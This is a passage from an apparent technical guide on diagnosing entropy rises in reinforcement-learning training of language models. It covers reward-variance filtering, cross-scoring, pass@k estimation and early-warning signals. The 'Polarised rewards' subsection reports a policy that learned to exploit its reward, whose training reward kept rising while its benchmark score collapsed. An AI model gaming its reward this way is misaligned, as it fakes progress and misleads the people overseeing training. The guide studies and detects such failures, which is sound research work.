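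Wang and colleagues also tested keeping only the prompts with the highest reward variance or only those with the lowest. Keeping the lowest instead of the highest reduced peak success from 44% to 29% and retrieval accuracy from 0.89 to 0.47, and raised entropy from 1.47 to 5.31. This supports the link between weak reward differences and noisy entropy. But 29% is still better than the 17% reached with no filter, which is hard to explain if low-variance prompts cause the harm.

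Filtering by reward variance works best when some prompts have much higher variance than others. The standard deviation of the prompts' variances was 1.16 to 1.29 times their mean in two Sokoban settings, where filtering helped. It was 0.33 times the mean in a FrozenLake setting, where filtering lowered success by 5 points. Random rewards also cause problems because they raise the variance without helping the policy learn. When Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake's ice more slippery, input dependence fell, entropy rose, and the filter's advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the movement was random.

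Milder filters are already common. DAPO drops prompts whose rollouts all receive the same reward, and *ReNCE* (2026) reports a significant benefit from using only prompts on which at least half the rollouts fail. These filters may mostly speed up training. *Prompt replay* (2026) greatly reduced the number of prompts with no reward variance and reached high accuracy sooner than its baseline, but their accuracies eventually converged.

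### Copied prompts, shared methods and cost

A policy can score well by copying a detail from the prompt into a template. Suppose every token in a trace is equally likely after all eight prompts in a batch, except for one number that has a probability of 90% after its own prompt and 1% after each of the others. The trace scores 2.00 nats out of a possible 2.08, and retrieval picks the right prompt. A math solution of several thousand tokens contains many such numbers, so retrieval accuracy should stay near 100% even if most of the argument has become generic. The *RAGEN-2* experiments used small models and mostly short tasks, with at most five turns in the grid puzzles, so they don't establish how the measure behaves on long reasoning.

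The average gap in log-likelihood between a trace's own prompt and the others is more informative here, because it has no ceiling. It is 4.5 nats for the template with one copied number and would be much larger for a trace that uses the prompt throughout. Deleting any restatement of the problem before scoring also helps. Keeping the restatement but scoring only the text after it would be misleading, because the later text can be predicted from the copy. Once a trace contains "x + 3 = 7", the step "x = 4" is likely after any prompt.

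A low mutual information score can also be misleading. Prompts that call for the same method produce similar reasoning, and useful exploration can make reasoning more similar across prompts. If a policy that always used algebra on one problem and geometry on another starts trying both methods on both, the method no longer identifies the prompt. Entropy rises and mutual information falls, as in template collapse, but the policy may be learning which method works better. Scoring a fixed set of prompts that need clearly different methods reduces this ambiguity.

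Cross-scoring would also miss policy B. A stray token is about equally unlikely after every prompt, so it cancels out of the score, while the sensible text around it still identifies the prompt. It is therefore still necessary to count garbage tokens and measure tail mass.

Even reasoning that is specific to the prompt may not influence what the agent does. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) tests this by replacing an agent's reasoning with a trace that supports a different action, then checking whether the agent follows the prompt or the substituted reasoning. This test complements cross-scoring, which measures only whether the prompt affects the reasoning.

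Each trace is scored after every prompt, so the number of scorings grows with the square of the number of prompts. With 16 traces per prompt, eight prompts need 1,024 scorings and 64 prompts need 65,536. Wang and colleagues say that their measures need no additional model or inference pass, but ordinary training scores each trace only after its own prompt. The other 64,512 pairings in the larger batch would still need computing. Using one trace per prompt reduces the total to 4,096 but gives a sampling error of about 6 percentage points when retrieval accuracy is near 50%. An engineer could run this smaller test at regular checkpoints and score more traces when accuracy falls.

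## Comparing pass@1 and pass@k over training

Input dependence and strategy counts describe how a policy's responses vary, but we need success rates to tell whether the variation helps it solve problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one rollout is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. Verma treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability, because a user usually sees a single answer, and pass@k as a measure of coverage, meaning how many problems the policy can solve at all. We might expect coverage to grow if entropy is rising because the policy is trying more methods, and would expect reliability to fall if the cause is noise. Both curves can be misleading, pass@k more often than pass@1.

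### Estimating both from the same rollouts

If a policy solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − s)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so it depends on how success is spread among them. A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 50%. A policy that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is above 99.99%.

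We don't know s, so we have to estimate pass@k from n rollouts, of which c are correct. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, gives the standard unbiased estimator, which it credits to Chen and colleagues (2021):

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of sets of k rollouts that contain no correct rollout. If 4 of 64 rollouts are correct, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.694.

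Substituting c/n for s in the first formula gives 0.644, an estimate that is too low on average. Drawing exactly k rollouts and recording whether any is correct gives the right answer on average, although Verma calls this method biased. It has high variance because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. The combinatorial estimator has the same problem when k equals n, so n should be several times the largest k of interest. The same set of rollouts then gives pass@1 and pass@k for every k up to that largest value.

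One useful value of k is the GRPO group size. With groups of eight, pass@8 estimates the share of groups that contain at least one correct rollout for the policy to learn from, provided the evaluation uses the training prompts and sampling settings.

### Four joint trends

Suppose half the problems in a test set are easy for the policy and half are hard. Here are four ways pass@1 and pass@64 could move while entropy rises.

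| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 2% | 31.0% | 86.3% |
| Both rise | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 98.1% |
| Pass@1 rises, pass@64 falls | 90% | 0.5% | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Pass@1 falls, pass@64 rises | 50% | 4% | 27.0% | 96.3% |
| Both fall | 40% | 0.5% | 20.3% | 63.7% |

The easy problems have a pass@64 of almost exactly 100% in every row, so changes in the last column come only from the hard problems. Most of the change in pass@1 comes from the easy problems.

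If both measures rise, the added entropy isn't preventing the policy from learning. This is the most reassuring of the four trends, but it doesn't show that the policy has found new methods. Success on the hard problems could go from 2% to 5% because the policy carries out its old method more accurately, so *The Illusion of Diversity* warns that pass@32 depends on the accuracy of each attempt and doesn't directly measure the diversity of strategies. Better formatting can also raise both curves. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its base model on logic puzzles. They had to clarify the prompts and accept more answer formats to make the comparison fair, because the checker would have rejected many of the base model's answers over details such as how it wrote a fraction.

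Jiang and colleagues give an example of a benign rise in entropy. In their SIREN run, entropy increased slightly between steps 50 and 80 and later settled above that of the other methods, while pass@16 on the validation problems improved. Pass@16 fell in the runs whose entropy collapsed early.

If pass@1 rises and pass@k falls, the policy has become more reliable on problems it could already solve and has lost some that it solved only occasionally. Verma calls this sharpening, and it can happen even when entropy rises. On AIME 2024, ProRL had higher accuracy and slightly higher token entropy than its base model, but with 8,192 attempts per problem, ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3% of the exam and the base model 93.3%. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. This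 trend is poor evidence of garbage tokens, which would tend to lower pass@1, but it does mean that the extra entropy isn't widening coverage.

Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor. They prove that it never lowers pass@k for any k, so it can't produce this trend. In a real run, though, training on one prompt also changes the model's responses to other prompts.

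A fall in pass@1 with a rise in pass@k is the hardest trend to interpret. The policy may be trying new methods that often fail but sometimes solve a hard problem, in which case training should reinforce the successes and pass@1 should recover. Noise can also produce this trend by spreading the policy's guesses over more answers. We may learn little about a method from this trend, as the results for GTPO in *The Illusion of Diversity* show. GTPO uses entropy to adjust the learning signal. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it had lower average accuracy than GRPO (55.3 vs. 58.9) but slightly higher pass@32 (78.1 vs. 77.2). On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was lower on both measures.

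If pass@1 and pass@k both fall, something is probably wrong, but the cause isn't necessarily noise. Validation pass@16 was poor in Jiang and colleagues' run with a strong entropy bonus, where entropy exploded. But in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026), both measures fell because entropy was too low. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on example solutions for different numbers of epochs (passes through the data), then applied reinforcement learning. In one run where reinforcement learning began after 5.8 epochs, pass@1 fell from 0.085 to 0.020 between steps 50 and 200, and pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176. Over the same steps, the lowest token entropy among five probe problems dropped by 62%.

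If every problem had a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no successes, leaving the policy little to learn from. Pass@10 recovered to 0.331 by step 400 but never returned to its earlier level. A stricter checker or a shorter length limit could also lower both curves, so an engineer should rule those out before attributing the drop to the policy.

### When pass@k is too easy

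A flat pass@k doesn't rule out harmful noise. Suppose stray tokens start to ruin one in five solutions that would otherwise have been correct. On problems with a 50% success rate, pass@1 falls to 40%, but pass@16 only falls from 99.998% to 99.97%. On problems with a 2% success rate, pass@1 falls to 1.6% and pass@16 falls from 27.6% to 22.7%, a drop that can be detected with enough problems.

The value of k should therefore depend on how hard the problems are. Jiang and colleagues used 256 for the AIME, 128 for two easier competition sets and 16 for MATH-500. Pass@k can also saturate on training data if too few of the problems are hard enough for the chosen k. This happened in the vision-language runs of Wang and colleagues, where pass@8 saturated while semantic entropy still differed between the two methods.

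A high pass@k can also hide how fragile a policy is, because with a large k it measures whether the policy can ever solve a problem and gives little information about how often. Before reinforcement learning, Aphale and Liu's checkpoints all had a pass@64 between 0.897 and 0.932. During reinforcement learning, their best pass@10 ranged from 0.806 for the checkpoint with the least supervised training to 0.481 for the one with the most. These are averages over three seeds, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the difference.

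### Guessing and false successes

Guessing also raises pass@k. A policy that picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has little effect when k is small, with a pass@16 of only 1.6%. But its pass@256 is 23%, and with 8,192 attempts it would find the right answer to almost every problem.

Noise can raise pass@k. Suppose a policy always gives the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, so its pass@256 is zero. If half of its rollouts then become so incoherent that they end in a random integer from 0 to 999, its pass@1 rises only to 0.05%, but its pass@256 rises to 12%. On a chart of pass@256, this can look like the policy has learned something.

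For tasks with a fixed set of labels, *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes Reliable Pass@k, which requires the model to make correct predictions often and with confidence. For mathematics, Wu and colleagues point to CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct. Checking every response would take a lot of compute, but the problems with only one or two correct rollouts matter most. An engineer could read those rollouts, or have a language model judge them, before treating a rise in pass@k as exploration.

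### Counting gained and lost questions

Coverage near 50% on a 30-problem exam has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from the choice of problems alone. Comparing two checkpoints on the same problems removes much of this error, but the policy can still solve different problems at each checkpoint when the averages are the same. On a language benchmark of 50 questions, a 7-billion-parameter model and its trained version each solved 12, but only 10 of these were the same questions.

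Wu and colleagues compare a reference model and a trained one question by question. They sample the same number of responses from each, and count a question as solved by a model if the checker accepts at least one of its responses. Each question is then preserved (both models solve it), gained (only the trained model does), lost (only the reference model does) or unsolved (neither does). Deng and colleagues similarly track which problems remain unsolved after k rollouts.

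These are the counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2, with the model from which its training started as the reference.

| | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Unsolved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| All | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Wu and colleagues sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses per mathematics question for models from this size up to 14 billion parameters, and 1,024 or 2,048 per question on most other benchmarks. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 3.6 questions for every one it gained, and losses exceeded gains for all eight models in the study.

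The ratio partly reflects how many questions the reference model had already solved. It had solved 2,563 of the 3,404, so ProRL could lose about three times as many questions as it could gain. ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions the reference model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it hadn't. Coverage still shrank, but these rates are much closer than the raw counts.

Chance also moves questions between the categories. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a set of 8,192 responses will include a success only 63% of the time, and two such sets from the same model will disagree about that question almost half the time. But an unchanged model should produce gains and losses equally often, so we can judge a net change against the square root of the total number of changes. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had a net loss of 127 questions from 223 changes, which is about 8.5 times the square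 root of 223. On AIME 2024, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost three problems and gained none, but three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

Lucky guesses are harder to dismiss, because they favour the model whose answers vary more. The reference model's answer entropy on the mathematics benchmarks was twice ProRL's, so some of its extra successes may be accidental. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can matter with this many attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain everything, since ProRL-1.5B-v1 also lost 21 questions and gained 10 on a set of programming problems, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

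A monitoring run would use far fewer rollouts, so its lost questions need more caution. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every rollout on a question fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's success rate for that question is about 0.04% with 8,192 rollouts, 1.2% with 256 and 8.9% with 32. A question that the policy appears to have stopped solving in a 32-rollout evaluation may therefore still produce a success in many of its training groups.

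Wu and colleagues also tracked the counts over 300 steps of DAPO training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 256 responses per question. On OlympiadBench, the number of gained questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. Pass@256 dropped from 88.0% at the start to 79.7%. They report that coverage expanded temporarily on AIME 2025 and Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, but the largest net gain was one question on each, out of 30 and 272, which chance could easily produce.

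When entropy rises, the most useful checkpoint to compare against is the last one before the rise. A comparison with the original model would also include every question that the policy lost the ability to solve earlier in training.

### The dispute over widened ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is the best-known case for the sceptical view. As *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) summarises it, a trained model struggles to go beyond what its base model can solve. The summary also cites an earlier finding by Dang and colleagues that pass@k may decline as training continues, even while pass@1 improves.

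The paper that introduced ProRL disagrees. According to Wu and colleagues, it argues that new abilities fail to appear only in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that long training can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, reports results that give each side some support. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of ProRL-1.5B-v2's successes outside mathematics but only 0.7% within it.

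Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts should count. On one graph-colouring task, the base model almost never succeeded in a single attempt, while ProRL succeeded on 88% of questions. With 4,096 attempts per question, the base model reached 90% and ProRL 100%. Someone who cares about single answers would say that ProRL had acquired a new ability, while someone who looks only at the results for 4,096 attempts would see a small gain. For training in groups of eight, success within a few attempts matters more, because if the policy solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts, only about one group in 500 contains a success.

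Under either view, a slow decline in pass@256 relative to the base model is weak evidence that rising entropy is noise, because such declines are common in runs that improve pass@1. A fall in pass@1 on the same problems is much stronger evidence. But pass@256 doesn't always decline. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, by imitating solutions and with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and the imitation-trained model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

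Evaluations of agents need a limit on rounds of interaction as well as on attempts, because an agent that can call tools more times may solve more tasks. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@(k, T) as the success rate with k attempts and up to T rounds of interaction. This rate never falls as k or T increases, so raising T during a run could be mistaken for wider coverage. The paper compares the gain from doubling k with the gain from allowing one more round. If pass@(k, T) falls at a fixed T but recovers when T is raised, the policy can probably still solve the task but needs more rounds to do it.

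## Which signals give warning before outputs degrade

A fall in pass@1 is good evidence that a rise in entropy is harmful, but by then the policy is already worse. A more useful signal would change while the latest checkpoint is still sound. In several reports, researchers claim to have found such a signal, but few measured how early it changed, and most studied failures other than a rise in entropy.

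### Lead time and false alarms

Lead time is the number of training steps between a signal's alarm and visible degradation. To establish it, a study needs:

- an alarm rule chosen in advance, such as "entropy above 0.5 nats for ten consecutive steps"
- a dated onset of degradation, such as the first of three evaluations in a row with pass@1 at least five points below its earlier level
- the lead in every failed run, including runs where the alarm came late or never
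- the share of healthy runs in which the same rule fires.

Mei and colleagues' five-stage stress test shows how a warning threshold based on a single failed run can mislead. In the fifth stage, entropy crashed to 0.69 at step 4, the policy loss spiked 16 steps later, and learning stopped. A threshold of 0.69 based on that stage would have given false alarms in the first three stages, where entropy fell to 0.23, 0.69 and 0.62 but training produced good models. It would also have missed the fourth stage, which cut the score by more than half although entropy never went below 0.87.

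It is also easy to look back from a failure and find a curve that moved first. Suppose a dashboard has 20 independent curves, and each has a 10% chance of crossing its threshold by chance in any 50-step period. The probability that at least one crosses in the 50 steps before a failure is 88%.

Measuring how often a warning rule gives false alarms requires many healthy runs. If a rule never fires in three healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With no alarms in 20 healthy runs, the limit is 14%. The rate also depends on run length. A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm every 100 steps will fire in about 40% of healthy runs that last 1,000 steps.

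A noisy evaluation can delay detection of a drop in accuracy, which makes every other signal seem to give earlier warning than it does. For accuracy near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of 16.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. If accuracy falls by half a point per step, the drop exceeds the margin after about 33 steps with the small evaluation and 9 with the large one. Using the small evaluation would add about 24 steps to a signal's apparent lead.

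### The claim of 30 to 100 steps

In *What Broke & Why*, published in July 2026, Verma claims that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs appear in token entropy, the standard deviation of the reward, KL divergence, the gradient norm and the rate of format errors. For entropy, Verma suggests an alarm when the value stays below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. The chapter that makes the claim doesn't list the runs behind it, the dates of the alarms or the number of false alarms.

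Run logs elsewhere in the guide allow a partial check. In one run, a 14-billion-parameter coding model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. If the fall was linear, entropy passed 0.10 at about step 25, and the ten-step rule would have fired at step 34, after the collapse. If entropy fell by the same percentage at every step, the rule would have fired at about step 26. Verma says that entropy was sliding 30 steps before the reward made the failure obvious, but the rule might not have fired by the start of those 30 steps. Another coding run collapsed between steps 18 and 22, so no signal could have given 30 steps' warning.

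The entropy alarm detects falls in entropy, not rises. Two of Verma's runs had entropy explosions, both in a 4-billion-parameter search agent with an entropy bonus. The guide plots these runs by interpolating between a few logged values, so the plot can't show when an alarm would fire. The guide also gives no lead time for either run.

Verma reports that in four runs of a method that normalised each part of the reward separately, the number of turns the search agent took per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the baseline count, but calibrated that threshold on the same runs. The guide's summaries also describe two of the four runs as showing no learning, so it is unclear what fall in reward the spikes preceded.

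Extra turns can also indicate progress. Verma's most successful agent began to solve a hard set of multi-step questions when it learned to make 2.5 searches per question. A similar alarm on search count would have flagged this improvement if the agent had started below 1.67 searches per question.

### Update ratios after tool calls

Average entropy may give no warning. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training an agent with tools and tracking the absolute log-ratio between each token's probability under the policy and its probability under a reference policy. The 95th percentile of this value stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool calls. Loss, reward and average entropy showed no corresponding spike.

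The explanation is that tool results take the agent into contexts where the reference policy gives little probability to what the agent writes. Ratios there can be very large, and the variance of the update grows with their square. The standard formula for effective sample size shows how much a few large ratios matter:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is a token's ratio. If 999 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 55, the average absolute log-ratio is only 0.004, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 280.

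The 95th percentile would miss both that single token and policy B's leak, because each affects fewer than 5% of the tokens. Computing the percentile separately for each context makes it more sensitive. If text after tool calls made up 4% of all tokens, the pooled 95th percentile could still be a value from ordinary text even after a large shift in all the text that follows tool calls.

When Microsoft constrained the tools' outputs, the tail stopped growing, which supports the explanation. But Microsoft's report describes the experiments as small-scale and designed for clarity rather than statistical power, and it doesn't claim a precise order of thresholds. The report shows that a tail can grow while averages look stable, but it gives no date for a collapse, so it doesn't show how much warning the tail's growth provides.

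### Polarised rewards

The best-documented warning comes from Mei and colleagues, though it concerns a policy that learned to exploit its reward. They define polarisation as the fraction of rewards that are 0 or at least 0.99. Their rule stops training if a stage's polarisation exceeds the higher of 0.15 and twice the previous stage's value. The threshold column below follows from that rule.

| Stage | Polarisation | Threshold | Average training reward | Benchmark score |
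|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | – | 0.24 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.192 | 0.38 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.390 | 0.66 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.498 | 0.19 | No usable model |

The rule fires at the third stage, while the score is still good, and the score collapses in the fourth. Training reward kept rising through the collapse, so an independent evaluation is needed to find when degradation begins. Final entropy rose from 0.88 to 1.20 between the first two stages while the score improved slightly, so an alarm on rising entropy could have stopped training too soon.

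The alarm came one stage before the score collapsed, which is a coarse measure of lead time. If the fourth stage ran for 70 steps, as the fifth did, the collapse could have come at any point in that stage. The rule is also fragile because it compares each stage with the one before. A team that ignored the alarm at the third stage would have got no alarm at the fourth, because the threshold had risen to 0.390.

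Mei and colleagues report the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, but two series of stages are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The signal is also useful only with a graded reward, such as one from a rubric. With a pass-or-fail checker, every reward is 0 or 1, so polarisation is always 100%.

### Entropy that rises before a collapse

The closest evidence on entropy rises comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Llama3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B agents on AlfWorld, WebShop and a search task. Entropy rose sharply in all six combinations of model and task. On AlfWorld and the search task, reward had already plateaued when entropy rose.

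On WebShop, entropy rose before the Llama model's reward collapsed, but the paper describes such a drop only in this case. If the other five eruptions did not end in collapse, an alarm on every eruption would have been right one time in six. Entropy can also rise while a model improves. In Wu and colleagues' DAPO run, pass@1 climbed during the entropy spike, and the score stalled only later.

Other published alarms are for falling entropy. Aphale and Liu propose tracking how fast entropy falls early in training, because a single measurement before training can mislead. In the run where their coding model deteriorated, entropy and pass@1 fell over the same 150 steps, so the figures don't show that entropy fell first. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on text and images, declares a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward plateaus. Requiring both should reduce false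 alarms, but the rule can't fire until learning has stalled.

### Comparing the evidence

This table also includes two signals from earlier sections, rare tokens and retrieval accuracy.

| Signal | Claimed lead | Runs behind the claim | Model size | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dashboard measures (Verma) | 30 to 100 steps | Not listed | Not stated for the claim | Several, mainly entropy collapse |
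| Turns per question (Verma) | About 15 steps | Up to 4 | 4 billion | Breakdown of an agent's strategy |
| Tail of ratios after tool calls (Microsoft) | None in steps | Not given | Not given | Growing variance of updates |
| Polarised rewards (Mei and colleagues) | One training stage | One series at each size | 14 and 30 billion | Exploiting the reward |
| Entropy spike (Li and colleagues) | None in steps | 1 clear drop among 6 eruptions | 1 billion | Entropy rise |
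| Rare tokens (Zyphra) | "Often" earlier, no steps | Not given | 8 billion | Gibberish |
| Retrieval accuracy (*RAGEN-2*) | Under 200 steps | 1 | 3 billion | Template collapse |
| Mismatch between engines (Dong and colleagues) | None | One per setting | 30 billion | Engine mismatch |

The mismatch between engines grows slowly and gives no clear warning. Dong and colleagues compared three token-level clipping limits. Under the strictest, the share of clipped tokens rose from 0.24% at gradient step 4 to 0.35% at step 400. This share might be useful to watch, but they did not test it against a collapse whose timing was known.

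None of these signals has both a measured lead time and a measured false-alarm rate for harmful rises in entropy. Two of the rows that give a lead in steps (the dashboard measures and the turn count) come from a guide that advises readers to distrust results from a single seed.

### What the mechanism predicts

A policy must give stray tokens some probability before it can sample them, and it must sample them before they can spoil an answer. This suggests that tail mass should change first, then the text, then pass@1. But an alarm fires only when a change exceeds normal variation, so the alarms may fire in a different order.

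Suppose stray tokens have a total probability of one in a million at step 0, and that probability doubles every ten steps. Each batch contains a million tokens in responses of 1,000 tokens each. Half of the otherwise correct responses that contain a stray token fail, and pass@1 starts at 50%. The second column lists the smallest change that stands out, using invented but plausible values.

| Signal | Smallest change that stands out | Step |
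|---|---|---|
| Total probability of tokens that fail the garbage rule | From 1 to 2 in a million | 10 |
| Garbage tokens in the text | About 10 per batch | 33 |
| Pass@1 | From 50% to 45% | 78 |
| Tail mass outside the frozen nucleus | 0.1 percentage points | 100 |
| Average entropy | 0.02 nats | 100 |

Under these assumptions, checking the text for garbage gives 45 steps' warning before pass@1 falls, while tracking ordinary tail mass gives none. Tail mass includes every token outside the nucleus, many of them harmless, so its normal variation can hide a rise in garbage probability that is already ruining one response in ten. Summing the probability of only the tokens that fail the garbage rule removes most of this variation, and it doesn't require waiting for the policy to sample one.

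Longer responses shorten the warning. With 8,000 tokens per response and the same number of tokens per batch, pass@1 would reach 45% at about step 48, so the garbage count would give 15 steps of warning instead of 45. A faster leak would also shorten the warning. If the probability doubled every two steps instead of every ten, every signal would give a fifth as much warning.

Other causes of rising entropy don't imply the same order. In an agent's entropy eruption, valid trajectories lose probability, so success may fall at the same time as entropy rises, and the rise would give no early warning. A policy that keeps choosing among useless but sensible arguments may never write a garbage token, so counting garbage tokens would give no warning either.

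### An experiment to settle the order

A direct test would train the same model many times with each of two entropy coefficients, 0.001 and 0.005, and log every signal at every step. Jiang and colleagues' set-up with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a natural starting point because entropy exploded at step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005 but not with 0.001.

This outcome may not hold in other setups. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes preliminary runs with the same two coefficients in which the higher one prevented entropy collapse more effectively and gave better test results. A short pilot should therefore confirm that 0.005 causes damage, and the analysis should classify each run by what happened to its outputs, not by its coefficient.

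Twenty pairs would be reasonable. Both runs in a pair would start from the same weights and use the same random seed and prompt order, so that only the coefficient differs. Every few steps, the team would sample responses to a fixed set of at least 500 held-out problems. It would date the onset of degradation using pass@1 and readers who judge whether responses make sense without knowing which run they come from. Evaluating every five steps would leave each lead time uncertain by up to five steps.

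These pairs alone would make average entropy look like a better warning signal than it is. If entropy rises only in the runs that fail, any measure of entropy will separate them perfectly from the rest. The experiment also needs 20 runs in which entropy rises and the policy keeps improving. The controller from the SCOPE-RL experiments could produce these runs, since its best scores came from holding entropy near 0.50 nats.

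The team would then give every signal the same false-alarm rate, because otherwise a signal could gain a longer lead just by having a lower threshold. With 40 healthy runs, it could set each threshold so that the alarm fires in four of them, or 10%. The team should choose the thresholds on half of the runs, test them on the other half, and then swap the halves. It should also report false alarms separately for the 20 healthy runs with a benign rise, where an engineer most needs the signal. If all four false alarms occurred in those runs, the rate there would be 20%.

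For each signal, the results would give the share of failures it detected before onset and its median lead time. Late and missing alarms would count as failures to warn. Comparing two signals within the same runs shows which tends to fire first. Suppose garbage counts fired before average entropy in 15 of 20 failed runs. If either signal were equally likely to fire first, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

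If a coefficient breaks a run at step 40, no signal can give 100 steps of warning, so some runs should use values between 0.001 and 0.005 that cause a slower failure. The results would still apply only to damage from an entropy bonus. The team would have to repeat the comparison with eruptions in agent training and with penalties on wrong answers to find out whether the order holds for those causes. Sixty runs of a 7-billion-parameter model are expensive, so the team should probably start with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and repeat only the most promising comparisons at the larger size.

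## Setting up the monitors and acting on a rise in entropy

No signal has a proven record of early warning, so a monitoring plan should combine several. Some need little compute, so engineers can log them at every step. Others need extra rollouts or a second model, so it makes sense to run them at intervals or after an alarm. The limits below are starting points for each team to adjust to its own runs.

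### Before the run

The first step is to choose a probe set, a fixed set of held-out prompts that the policy answers under the same settings throughout the run. Five hundred problems are enough to track pass@1, and a subset of 100 can be used to measure pass@k and count strategies. Most of these should be problems that the starting model solves in 25% to 90% of attempts, so that 32 rollouts usually include at least eight correct ones. The rest should be problems it rarely solves, where a new method would matter most.

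The sampling settings also need to stay fixed, with a temperature of 1, no top-p or min-p filter, one length limit and one prompt template. Verma describes runs in which the same policy often made format errors in evaluation but none in training, because the two wrapped the prompt in different chat templates. Verma's remedy is to store a hash of the template (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) with the run's settings.

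Researchers should keep a frozen copy of the original model as a reference, even if the trainer doesn't use one. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) reports that TRL, a widely used training library, logs KL divergence for GRPO only if the run has a KL penalty.

Baseline ranges should come from early steps in which the policy is healthy, but not from the very first ones, because entropy usually drops steeply at the start. Steps 100 to 200 might suit a run whose entropy has settled by then and whose pass@1 is still rising. For each signal, the engineer records the mean and the step-to-step standard deviation, then freezes both, because a moving baseline would hide a slow increase. For example, if garbage tokens double every 100 steps, the current count is never more than about 18% above the average of the previous 50 steps, even though it grows eightfold in 300 steps.

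Response length needs a baseline too. Von Csefalvay suggests investigating when the mean changes by more than 30% or the variance by more than 50%. A change that large justifies looking at the responses but not stopping the run, since responses also grow longer in many successful runs.

Finally, the team needs old checkpoints to roll back to. To avoid filling the disk, Verma recommends keeping only the latest two on the training machine and copying checkpoints to separate storage. Without those copies, a team that saves every 50 steps and notices a problem 120 steps late has no healthy checkpoint left.

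### What to measure and how often

| When | What to measure | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Percentiles of token entropy, probability on a list of junk tokens, tokens that fail the lexical check, repetition, format errors, response length, reward spread within groups | Close to zero |
| Every 10 steps | Tail mass, KL divergence and surprise quantiles on 128 rollouts; pass@1 from one response to each of 500 probe problems | 1.5% |
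| Every 50 steps | Pass@8, answer entropy and strategy clusters from 32 rollouts on each of 100 probe problems; cross-scoring of 64 traces against 64 prompts | 3.8% |
| After an alarm | Reading flagged responses, deletion tests, a branching test | Depends on the test |

These estimates assume Jiang and colleagues' batch of 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and an average response of 2,000 tokens, so each step has about 2.05 million tokens. Generating a token takes roughly one forward pass, and training on it takes the equivalent of three. Each step therefore takes as much compute as about 8.2 million single-token forward passes.

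Scoring 128 rollouts under a reference model of the same size takes 0.26 million passes, or 0.3% of ten training steps. The 500 probe responses take another 1.2%. Every 50 steps, the 3,200 probe rollouts add 1.6%, clustering up to 800 correct solutions adds about 0.2%, and the 4,096 cross-scorings add 2.0%. The total is a little over 5%. With the batch of 512 prompts and 8 rollouts used in the SCOPE-RL experiments, the same measurements would take a quarter of that share.

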